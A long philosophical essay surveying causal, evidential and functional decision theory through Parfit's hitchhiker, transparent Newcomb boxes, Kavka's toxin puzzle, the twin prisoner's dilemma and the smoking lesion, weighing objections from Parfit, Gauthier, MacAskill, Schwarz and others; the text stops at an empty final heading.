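In Newcomb's problem, the agent does not know what the predictor has done when she chooses. Causal and evidential reasoners can agree that her choice is evidence about the prediction, but they disagree about whether that evidence should affect what she does. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent chooses whether to pay the driver after he has predicted that she will and has driven her to town. Because she already knows the prediction, causal and evidential reasoners both refuse to pay. Most of them never reach town, because the driver predicts that they will refuse and leaves them to die in the desert.

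In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he promises the only other driver a large reward for taking him home. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he won't pay. The driver can tell this too, so Parfit spends the night in the desert. He would have done better as someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him.

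Yudkowsky and Soares raise the stakes. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to town if she will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't make her pay once they arrive, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her. Count death in the desert as zero, and suppose that everyone promises to pay but only some people would do it:

Payers: 0.99 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) + 0.01 × 0 = 989,010

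Non-payers: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10,000

So being a payer is worth $979,010, and it would be worth something with any driver who is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

Once the traveller is in town, she is safe whatever she does next, and she ends up with $1,000,000 if she walks off and $999,000 if she pays. Under CDT she walks off. She also walks off under EDT, because she already knows that the driver rescued her, and paying is evidence only that she will be $1,000 poorer. Under FDT she pays. The driver's judgement depended on what her decision function would return in town, so she compares an expected $989,010 from paying with an expected $10,000 from walking off.

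If 100 payers and 100 non-payers break down in the desert, 99 payers and one non-payer reach town. That non-payer is the richest survivor, but the other 99 non-payers die.

Parfit argues that nobody can decide to do what she knows she won't do. If the traveller knows that she never acts against her own interests, she knows that she will leave without paying, so she can't decide to pay while she is still in the desert. If she can decide to pay, she is no longer that kind of person.

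### The same problem with boxes

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, has the same structure. One box always holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other if he expects the agent, on seeing both boxes full, to leave the thousand behind. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as equivalent to the hitchhiker, and so does *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020). The payoffs match if we assume that an agent who finds the second box empty takes the $1,000:

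| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable prediction, she gives up $1,000 | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Favourable prediction, she keeps it | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Unfavourable prediction | $0 | $1,000 |

Every figure on the right is $1,000 higher, which can't affect what she should do. Yet some philosophers have the intuition that she should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because one story makes the spare money vivid and the other makes death vivid, or because people feel they owe something to a driver who saved their life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But if paying seems right because of gratitude, the hitchhiker case doesn't support the view that a purely self-interested agent should pay. To test that view, we have to assume that she cares only about her life and her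 money.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on the fact that followers of FDT nearly always find the second box full. Given advance notice, an agent following either CDT or EDT would bind herself to leave the thousand. They argue that if it is rational to bind herself, it is also rational to behave predictably as though she had. They also think a correct theory should endorse its own use, whereas a causal reasoner who could rewrite her future decision-making would stop following CDT. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this and don't see it as a fault. All these arguments infer the merits of an act from the merits of being a certain sort of agent, an inference Parfit had attacked more than thirty years earlier.

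### Making oneself irrational

Parfit was writing about what he calls the Self-interest Theory, under which a person's one supremely rational aim is that her own life go as well as possible. It is irrational, on this theory, for her to do what she believes will be worse for her. The traveller should therefore make herself trustworthy if she can, because trustworthy people get rides. If she succeeds and later pays, her payment is irrational. Parfit sees no contradiction. People who never act against their interests do badly in the desert, but someone who accepts the theory doesn't have to recommend being like them. He compares the theory to a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate and isn't to blame if the patient stays and dies.

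He supports this with a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless the man opens his safe. If he opens it, the robber may kill the whole family to avoid leaving witnesses. If he refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show that he is serious. The man drinks a drug that makes him briefly insane. He reels around the room, asking the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats and torture can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber can only flee.

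It was rational for the man to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" and thinks any plausible theory should agree with both judgments. The case is a counterexample to the principle that if it is rational to give oneself a motive, and irrational to get rid of it, then acting on that motive can't be irrational.

Parfit uses the example of Kate to argue that someone can act irrationally in this way and still be rational overall. Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. This desire makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work until she collapses and becomes depressed. She thinks happiness is what matters for her, and she knows that if she eased off she would be happier and her books only slightly worse. But she also knows that she would ease off only if she cared less about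 the books, and that her work would then bore her. So she admits that her overwork is irrational but denies that she is, because the motives that sometimes lead her to act against her own interests are still the best ones for her to have.

An obvious objection is that nobody forces Kate to overwork. Her defence assumes that her actions follow from her strongest desire. Parfit concedes that if she could stop by an effort of will, she is irrational, though "only in a very weak sense", because stopping would be very hard and it would be irrational to change herself to make it easier. The defence fits the traveller well, because if a moment's thought at the cash machine would have changed her mind, she never really had the disposition to pay, and the driver would probably have left her in the desert.

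### Gauthier's argument from sincerity

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, denies that the act is irrational. He adapts an example from David Hume in which one farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's the week after. Both would gain by harvesting together. But once the neighbour has helped her, helping him in return would take work and gain her nothing. She is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so her reputation doesn't matter, and she has no particular feelings about him. He is a good judge of sincerity and won't help unless she can sincerely assure him that she will return the favour.

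Gauthier points out that she can't give this assurance if she believes that she acts on her best reasons and that she will have better reason to break it. If her reasons for acting always come directly from the aim that her life go well, she harvests alone and her life goes worse. He proposes that she compare whole courses of action instead. The best would be to sincerely assure her neighbour that she will help him and then not do so. That could happen, but she can't choose it, because in choosing to give a sincere assurance she intends to honour it. Of the courses she can choose, the best is to give the assurance and keep it, and this is her reason for helping when his turn comes.

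Someone might reply that harvesting alone is the best she can do, given that she is rational. Gauthier answers that rationality is not a limitation of that kind. A poor liar can't deceive people, but a rational person can do anything that she would do if she had sufficient reason. If acting successfully on her reasons makes her do worse by her own aim than she might have done, he suspects that we have misdescribed her reasons. (He admits that no account of deliberation removes the problem completely, because she deliberates at different times and things look different from each.)

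In his work on nuclear deterrence, Gauthier had also argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit answers that the policy doesn't require the acts. The traveller's disposition to pay gets her out of the desert, and on his view the payment is only an unwelcome side effect.

Parfit also reports Shelly Kagan's objection to an earlier argument in which Gauthier used the Self-interest Theory to support his own theory. If the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two conflict. If the Self-interest Theory is false, its implications are not evidence for anything. The same objection applies to anyone who supports FDT by arguing that causal reasoners would choose to become something like FDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid it by saying only that CDT's failure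 to endorse itself counts against CDT. Parfit would not accept this either. He thinks it natural to hope that the best theory of rationality would recommend believing it, but sees no reason to assume that it must. In his later paper he imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that only someone called Bertie in a pink bow tie can act rationally, a belief that would benefit them but still be false.

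### A reward for the intention alone

Gauthier's argument depends on a link between intending to do something and having reason to do it. Kavka (1983) isolates that link in *The Toxin Puzzle*. A billionaire offers someone a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which would be in her account hours earlier.

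A million dollars is well worth a day's illness, but by the afternoon drinking will gain her nothing. If she can see this at midnight, it is hard to understand how she could intend to drink, just as it was hard to see how the traveller could decide to pay. The puzzle doesn't require perfect detection. Wapner (2024) gives current estimates that lie detection correctly identifies truths 70–80% of the time, and lies equally often. At 75%, someone who truthfully says that she intends to drink can expect $750,000 on average, and someone who lies about it $250,000.

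The puzzle also reveals an ambiguity in the hitchhiker case. The billionaire pays for an intention, so if she sincerely intends to drink and then changes her mind at noon, she keeps both the million and her health. He was right about her intention, though a predictor who forecast that she would drink would have been wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares first describe a driver who detects lies, which seems to concern what the traveller intends in the desert, and then treat him as someone who predicts what she will do in town. The two descriptions agree only if travellers correctly foresee their own behaviour. If the driver detects only present intentions, a traveller who promises sincerely and later changes her mind gets the full $1,000,000. FDT gives her a reason to pay only to the extent that the driver's reading depends on what she would actually do in town.

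According to MacIntosh's (2022) summary of Gauthier's conditions, an agent can rationally intend an act only if she can expect that doing it will be rational, and she can never rationally act on an intention if she expects to end up worse off than if she had never formed it. Someone who drinks the toxin has a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than having neither. The traveller who pays is alive and $1,000 poorer. Neither act violates the second condition, so both people can apparently form their intentions without expecting to act irrationally.

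### Testing the step from disposition to act

Chappell, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, criticizes a principle popular on the discussion forum LessWrong, that it is rational to act on whatever dispositions one would wish to have. Yudkowsky had written that a rational person never envies another's mere choices. He was discussing an example of Joyce's in which Rachel takes both of Newcomb's boxes while Irene takes one and gets rich, and he held that Rachel envies only Irene's choice. In Chappell's view, Rachel instead wishes she had had Irene's disposition when the predictor examined her and had then taken both boxes anyway.

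Some of Chappell's cases are easy to answer. In one, a demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is more than minimally rational. In another, somebody gives prizes for honestly believing the conclusion of a bad argument. A commenter replied that such cases reward or punish how people think, regardless of what they do, whereas theories such as UDT are for cases in which the world responds only to what the agent would do. That seems a fair answer to both cases.

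That objection doesn't work against Chappell's other case, which he adapts from Parfit. Tom always carries out his threats, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them, then takes a pill that turns him, just as visibly, into someone who ignores every threat, and Tom leaves him alone. One day Tom's mind slips and he makes the threat again. Joe ignores it, and the bomb goes off. Until the slip, Tom had been responding to what Joe would do, so he was not merely rewarding a style of thought. Joe had good reason to take the pill, but Chappell thinks his decision to ignore the last threat was still disastrously foolish.

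Parfit distinguishes three versions of Gauthier's principle. They give different results for Joe and for the traveller:

| Acting on a disposition is rational if the agent … | Does this make it rational for Joe to ignore the last threat? | Does it make it rational for the traveller to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| reasonably expected to gain by acquiring it | Yes | Yes |
| still has reason to think that acquiring it made her life go better | No, unless it had already done him more good than it now does harm | Yes |
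| has reason to think that having it now makes her life go better | No | No |

Gauthier began with the first version and accepted what it implies about cases like Joe's. He later moved to the second, which handles Joe's case as Chappell tells it. Parfit then changes the story so that the disposition had once saved the man's life. The second version implies that the man should die over a trifle because the disposition benefited him in the past. Parfit thinks that staying true to a commitment makes some sense for promises but very little in this case.

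The third version removes the problem but weakens Gauthier's position. Once the traveller reaches the cash machine, her disposition to pay will bring her no further benefit unless she is negotiating another rescue, so she should keep the money.

The armed robbery case raises a similar problem for Gauthier. He said that the father's mad behaviour was rational because it convinced the robber that threats were useless. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber watched the father take the drug and knows what it does. The father now burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The act achieves nothing, but Gauthier has to call it rational because it comes from a disposition that is saving the father's life.

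Chappell and Parfit have the stronger argument. A useful disposition can produce an irrational act, and the burnt manuscripts are a very clear example. Paying the driver may still be rational, but the usefulness of being a payer isn't enough to show that it is. FDT offers a better reason, since the driver's decision depended on whether the traveller would pay, while the robber's doesn't depend on whether the father burns anything. This less clearly separates the traveller from Joe, because Tom normally did respond to whether Joe would give in.

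### One score for each thing we assess

MacAskill's proposal in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* would allow different verdicts on the traveller's disposition and her payment. He calls anything a theory assesses, such as an act, a character or a set of rules, an "evaluative focal point". A theory can assess a focal point directly, by its own results, or indirectly, by its relation to something else. Rule-consequentialists, for instance, assess rules by their results and acts by whether they conform to the best rules. MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares usually treat procedures and acts in the same way. If so, FDT is a theory of which decision procedure to follow, while CDT and EDT are criteria of right action, and it is odd to present them as rivals.

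He would rather assess everything directly, by its own expected utility, and he calls this global expected utility theory. He prefers the causal version. Applied to the hitchhiker, it gives two comparisons:

Disposition, assessed in the desert: 989,010 for paying, 10,000 for not paying

Act, assessed in town: 999,000 for paying, 1,000,000 for not paying

The right disposition therefore leads to the wrong act. A rule such as "repay anyone who rescues you" would get its own score, based on all the occasions when she might apply it. MacAskill dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality", but he reaches the same verdicts on the hitchhiker as Parfit.

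Andreou doubts that verdicts on acts and procedures really conflict like this. She suggests that they will agree about which option is best if we evaluate both as wholes, or both through time. MacAskill's comparisons do mix the two, judging the disposition by the entire journey but the act only by what happens after the traveller reaches town. Over the whole journey, promising and then paying is much better than staying in the desert. From the cash machine onwards, the disposition to pay costs her $1,000, just as the act does.

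So the conflict comes at least partly from the time of assessment. MacAskill can correctly reply that the traveller at the cash machine has no choice left to make about the journey. But then he should also say that the right disposition for her at that moment is to walk off without paying. He can still say that it was right for her to be disposed to pay when the driver looked at her.

### Two ways to count success

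In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains his objections to a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares that he had refereed for a philosophy journal. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that followers of FDT do better than followers of CDT. Schwarz replies that this depends on how we measure success.

One way to compare decision procedures in a particular case is to look at agents who face the same decision problem. Among travellers who have reached town, a follower of CDT has $1,000,000 and a follower of FDT has $999,000. Schwarz himself discusses a version of the transparent boxes in which the predictor simply forecasts one-boxing or two-boxing. There the follower of CDT finishes $1,000 ahead whether the second box is full or empty.

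The other way is to count which problems each agent faces. Most followers of FDT reach the cash machine and most followers of CDT don't, so FDT's followers average $989,010 and CDT's average $10,000. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count this, and that an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime should certainly do so. But he sees no guarantee that FDT would win even then, since somebody might set out to punish its followers.

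Schwarz offers another case where followers of FDT do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT had recommended against children, he might well not exist, so under FDT he has children and is miserable. A follower of CDT would stay childless and be happier. One reader objected that the story needs an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned this way, because the first would have had no such reason to have children. Schwarz replied that his cases don't assume perfect correlation, and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in this one.

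The same reader complained that if predictors are perfect, the situations in which CDT does better never arise. Schwarz answered that his predictors are very reliable but not perfect, so the situations are possible. He thought it better to judge a theory by how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, however they came about, though he admitted that he couldn't prove this to someone who disagreed. The choice of test matters in the hitchhiker case, because his test gives a non-payer in town as much weight as a payer in town, although only one non-payer in a hundred gets there.

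Schwarz also points out that the engineer could change what the agent cares about and leave her decision theory alone. If breaking her word would bother the traveller more than losing $1,000, she pays under CDT, so the driver takes her to town. She would still take both transparent boxes, because that breaks no promise. Yudkowsky and Soares found it inconsistent to endorse both choices, but we would expect people to do so if they imagine a traveller with ordinary scruples. The success of trustworthy people is therefore not evidence that they follow FDT.

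### Keeping the behaviour and giving up the word

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, Schmied tries to keep the traveller's behaviour while conceding that her payment is irrational. Everyone agrees that, if she can, she should bind herself in advance to pay. Schmied proposes a single general commitment, made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. At the cash machine, someone who has made this "great commitment" thinks that paying is obviously irrational, but she feels loyal to her past self and can't imagine walking off. Schmied compares this to telling oneself at night to get up early, which can work even if one doesn't feel like it in the morning.

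Decision theory would then be about which choices are rational, and commitment theory about how to make one's future self choose irrationally when that is worth doing. In practice the traveller would act as she does under FDT, and so would the agent in MacAskill's Bomb case, who follows the best policy even though it means certain death. A causal reasoner can accept all this, because committing before she meets the driver helps to cause her rescue. The scope of the commitment is less clear. One reader wondered whether he had just committed himself to always saying $9 in a game about dividing $10.

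Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, objected in the comments to giving up the word "rational". He cares more about what the word means than about making the advice palatable, partly because he isn't sure what concrete advice these theories give. He sees rationality as a central part of what people should do. Before anyone concedes that we should force our future selves to be irrational, he wants to be sure there is no more elegant account on which we always do what is rational. Schmied replied that commitment theory is not Schmied's preferred view, and that it is often easier in conversation to begin with the smaller claims. Schmied added that rationality perhaps has two facets, one for choosing and one for committing. According to a later comment in the exchange, a compromise might win more people over at first but leave the concept more confused in the long run.

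Whether we call paying "irrational" also matters in practice. A traveller who thinks at the cash machine that paying is obviously irrational must have been able, in the desert, to intend to pay anyway. Gauthier thinks that someone who believes she is rational can't form that intention unless she first makes herself irrational in the right way. Parfit thinks people can sometimes acquire a disposition while believing it would be irrational to act on it, though they might need drugs or hypnosis.

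## The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

A twin who reasons exactly as the agent does doesn't need to predict the agent's choice, because she will make the same choice when she decides for herself. The predictor in Newcomb's problem and the driver in the desert both have to work out what the agent will do.

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent a perfect psychological twin as her opponent. The two sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each cares only about her own money, and each knows that the other will go through the same considerations in the same way. The agent's payoffs are these:

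| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another form. Even the payoffs here match those in Newcomb's problem if we read "twin cooperates" as "predictor expected one box".

Under CDT, the agent holds her twin's choice fixed, since nothing she does can affect it. Defecting then gains her $1,000 more than cooperating, whatever the twin does, so she defects. The twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000. Under EDT, the agent treats her own choice as evidence of her twin's. She would learn from cooperating that her twin cooperates too, and from defecting that her twin defects, so cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to her and defection $1,000, and she cooperates.

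She also cooperates under FDT, and for the same two figures, but she reaches them differently. She regards her reasoning as a single computation running in both rooms, so both players cooperate if it outputs "cooperate" and both defect if it outputs "defect". She therefore asks what follows if this computation gives a particular output, whereas under CDT she asked what her act causes.

An outside reader, whose comments appear in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), thought this change of question was FDT's real contribution. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work.) He thought the problem was that people had been unable to formalise problems with very good predictors, not that the existing decision theories were wrong. In his view, standard methods give the right answer once the agent chooses between possible outputs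 of her algorithm. Schmied quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who suspects that academics' lack of interest in such theories comes largely from a disagreement about what decision theory is for.

### Comparing the twins' winnings

Two followers of FDT leave with $1,000,000 each, while two followers of CDT leave with $1,000 each. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* counts this as a win for FDT, but the comparison changes the opponent along with the agent. The environment is adaptive, so if we replace the agent with a defector, her copy becomes a defector too. If we hold the opponent fixed, a defector always finishes $1,000 ahead of a cooperator, but that comparison requires twins who choose differently, which the case rules out.

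Causal theorists say that defecting dominates cooperating. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every way of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance. If we hold fixed the match between the twins' choices, rather than the other twin's choice, switching from defection to cooperation gains $999,000. So anyone who appeals to dominance has already assumed what to hold fixed.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Benja Fallenstein argue that someone programming an agent to play against its own copy shouldn't have it follow CDT. They add that the copy needn't be perfect. If the opponent makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise, the payoffs above give an expected payoff of $900,000 for cooperating and $101,000 for defecting.

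A causal theorist can agree about the programming, because whoever writes the algorithm causes both copies to run it. Schwarz grants that twins who cooperate fare better, but still thinks each of them should defect. As with the hitchhiker, he would rather change what they care about. Suppose the agent values her twin's money as much as her own. If the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth $2,000,000 to her and defecting is worth $1,001,000. If the twin defects, cooperating is worth $1,001,000 and defecting is worth $2,000. She therefore cooperates under CDT. Neal's simulated agent one-boxed because she cared what the real person would get, but he still thinks ordinary players who care only about themselves should defect. He thinks their situation resembles the impersonal Newcomb problem, in which one forecast covers a whole population.

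In the earlier cases, a causal reasoner would have bound herself if given the chance before the scan or the ride. The same is true of twins if one was made by copying the other, because a promise made before the copying would affect both. But two people might also have come to reason alike independently, and they would never have had such an opportunity. If one of them binds herself to cooperate, then according to CDT she gives up $1,000 without changing the other's choice. An argument that these twins should cooperate therefore needs the idea that one computation settles both choices, since the value of commitment isn't enough to support it.

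### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain this idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The designs differ, but both calculators work properly, and someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be nearly certain that the other shows 7336 too, although neither display affects the other. The calculators probably have a common cause somewhere in the history of arithmetic, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the inference would be just as good if humans had built one and aliens who discovered arithmetic independently had built the other. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function.

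Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator shows, her notes depend on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. Two things that match only by coincidence don't depend on each other subjunctively. Suppose the scribe's calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink. If she had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

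An agent can follow FDT in four steps:

1. She models the world. Besides probabilities, her model needs a graph of what depends on what, and the graph must have places for the outputs of mathematical functions as well as for physical events.
2. She finds the place for her own decision function, applied to the situation she is in, and sees where the arrows from it lead. Against her twin, one arrow leads to her own choice and another to the twin's.
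3. She sets the function's output to "cooperate", recalculates everything that the arrows lead to, and leaves the rest alone. She then does the same for "defect".
4. She compares the expected utilities, $1,000,000 and $1,000, and returns the output with the higher one.

Her model has to include a placeholder for the result of the calculation she is doing. This isn't viciously circular, because she can include the placeholder before she knows the result, and a theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

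If the opponent is not an exact copy, the arrow from the agent's function to the opponent's choice is weaker or absent. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* gives the example of two agents whose decisions are 80% correlated. Setting the agent's function to "cooperate" then makes the opponent cooperate with probability 0.8. With the payoffs above, cooperating has an expected payoff of $800,000 and defecting $201,000. The agent defects against a follower of CDT, because that opponent's choice doesn't depend on the agent's function.

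Yudkowsky and Soares found that it doesn't help for her to ask instead what would happen if she used a different function, because a predictor forecasts the function she actually uses. To get the right answer in Newcomb's problem, she would have to imagine him forecasting as if her actual function behaved like the new one, which is what she was trying to avoid. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) avoids the difficulty by writing the dependence into the decision problem. Each problem includes a function that takes the agent's policy and returns the policies of everyone whose behaviour depends on hers. For an exact copy, it returns the same policy. This makes the mathematics clean, but whoever states the problem must already know the dependence.

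### One-boxing and smoking

The smoking lesion problem shows which correlations FDT ignores. In it, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Gibbard and Harper saw that renaming the problem's parts turns it into Newcomb's problem. The lesion becomes a predisposition to take both boxes, the cancer becomes a forecast of two-boxing, and smoking becomes taking both boxes. They concluded that a rational agent can't both one-box and smoke, but must either one-box and abstain, as under EDT, or two-box and smoke, as under CDT.

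Yudkowsky argued that Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem differ even for a causal reasoner. She would accept a binding commitment to one-box if it took effect before the predictor made his forecast, because it would make her likely to get the million, but she would reject a binding commitment never to smoke, even if it took effect before the cancer spread, because it would do nothing for her health.

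Under FDT, the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's decision function, but whether she gets cancer does not. She can therefore one-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem by following a single rule.

The lesion works through the agent's desires, so Yudkowsky and Soares give her one set of desires if she has the lesion and another if she doesn't. Each set gives her a different decision function, and she can't tell which one she is running. Let p be her probability of having the lesion. If the function that goes with the lesion returns "smoke" instead of "refrain", her expected utility rises by p × 1,000, because that function controls what she does only if she has the lesion. The probability of the lesion stays at p whatever the function returns.

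Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the smoking lesion problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. An evidential reasoner can face the problem as described only if she lives among people who choose differently from her and doesn't know it. So the case helps show how FDT works but is poor evidence against EDT.

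They prefer a problem in which the agent may take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she will need a $1,000 medical check. Suppose she is almost sure that she will take the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray had struck her, so EDT values it at about −$900. She therefore takes the $1, which confirms her original belief. Under CDT and FDT, she ignores this correlation and takes the $100. The evidential reasoner's beliefs are accurate here, though the example depends on her starting out expecting to make a silly choice.

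### Supposing something impossible

Step 3 contains the gap that Yudkowsky and Soares concede in their theory. If the agent's function in fact returns "cooperate", supposing that it returns "defect" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 does not equal 7336.

Schwarz has three worries about this. First, mathematicians who suppose something false, as in a proof that there is no largest prime, accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so an agent who supposes in this way that FDT recommends two-boxing when it doesn't can conclude that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million and that it contains a round square. Second, she presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic while she makes the supposition, but arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, so her probabilities no longer obey the usual laws. Third,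 it is unclear how far the change spreads. Suppose FDT returns one act for this problem and another for a different problem. If imagining a different answer here also changes the answer there, she may have to choose an act now because of the advantages of another act in another problem.

He asks why the agent can't suppose something contingent instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who defects". Agents of that kind are possible, even if they don't follow FDT. This avoids supposing something impossible, but we still need to know whether her twin changes with her. If we change only her, she defects, as under CDT. If we change everything that her being a defector is evidence for, we get a form of EDT.

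Yudkowsky and Soares see the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians could reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation had to be impossible. An agent who is still deliberating is in a similar position, since she doesn't yet know what her function returns. This reply seems fair while she is unsure, but it helps less once she has seen that FDT recommends cooperating, because she then has to compare cooperation with an output she knows is impossible.

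Demski answered the worry about probabilities in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* by pointing to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that doesn't require an agent to be certain of everything her beliefs imply. But he conceded that researchers had so far used it only to define something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities. He said the difficulty would seem damning if some other theory could avoid it, but he thought none could. In his view, physics is mathematics, so a causal reasoner who imagines a different act must in the end imagine different mathematics.

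Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar charge against CDT. They say that imagining a different act while keeping the agent's decision function fixed is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. Schwarz denies that causal theorists do this. When they ask what would happen if the agent took one box, he says, they can imagine her decision function returning "one box". He adds that the versions of CDT developed by Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms certainly don't need impossible suppositions. Schwarz's argument is stronger. A causal theorist has to decide what else to keep fixed when the act changes, but an ordinary change in the past or in the agent's character can allow for the different act.

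Some critics think nothing could fill the gap. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that the obvious repair turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT. The repair is to ask what the agent would expect if she learned that her function returned a given act. If a gene made people two-box and the predictor looked only for the gene, learning that her function returned "one box" would make her expect the million, so she would one-box. She would also stop smoking in the lesion case.

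We could let her count only what she would learn about other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion. The blogger responds by adding an algorithm to the story that checks whether she has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Refraining is now good news about the algorithm's output, so she refrains, though she has no more control over her health than before. The example is a strong argument that the arrows in an FDT agent's graph can't simply stand for correlations between algorithms.

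### Predictors who run something else

MacAskill points out that a predictor needn't run the agent's algorithm, or anything like it. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, the predictor might only ask where the agent comes from. Or he might paint the transparent box in her favourite colour, knowing that she will find it hard to leave behind. On the natural reading of FDT, these are mere correlations, and she should take both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT leads to two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate it.

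Demski is willing to accept two-boxing against such weak methods. He also thinks the dependence may be partial. If 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that inclines people to two-box, and the agent two-boxes because of it, then imagining that she chose differently may mean imagining that those 10% did too, which might not be enough to change the forecast.

The same doubt applies to the hitchhiker case. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 defence of FDT, leaves the problem of impossible suppositions to specialists and uses the hitchhiker as a realistic example. One commenter objected that a human driver reads facial expressions and isn't running anything close to the traveller's algorithm, so a traveller following FDT wouldn't pay him. Another suggested that a human can follow FDT only in a human way, which other humans may be rather good at predicting. But a reply in the same exchange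 said that under FDT it doesn't matter how accurate the prediction is, only whether the driver is running the same algorithm. If so, FDT gives the traveller no reason to pay a driver who merely reads her face, however accurate he is.

MacAskill adds that there is no sharp line between a correlation and a prediction. Suppose a physical process makes people one-box and also puts money in their boxes. Under FDT, the agent two-boxes. But if the process puts the money there through someone who looks at it and works out what the agent will do, the agent has to switch to one-boxing at some point as that person becomes more sophisticated. Demski replied that every theory based on expected utility has such switching points, because a tiny change can always tip the balance between two options. However, an ordinary switch happens where the options are almost equally good, so a mistake there makes little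 difference. In MacAskill's series, the advantage could jump from $1,000 for two-boxing to $979,000 for one-boxing.

MacAskill's most basic objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "negative" there too, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then negates it, but if it means "positive", the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that which description is correct depends only on our interpretation. On a permissive enough interpretation, some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function, and she would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

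Demski agreed that a good account must not have this result. He thinks that we need facts about computation anyway, for example to say which organisms are suffering, and that it wouldn't be a serious problem if these facts were partly subjective, since probabilities are too. This is a reason to want an account of such facts, but he doesn't provide one.

In one special case, we can show how two different programs depend on each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) discusses programs called FairBots, which play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. A FairBot cooperates if it can find a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots with different limits both cooperate if the limits are large enough. They run on separate computers and print their answers at the same moment, so neither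 answer causes the other. If the second FairBot defected against the first, there would be no valid proof that it cooperates, and the first would defect as well. No program can exploit a FairBot, so it makes no sense to hold the FairBot's answer fixed while the opponent's varies. A causal theorist can still explain why someone should write such a program, because the opponent will read it. People also can't read each other's minds the way these programs read each other's code.

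### Looking for a usable match

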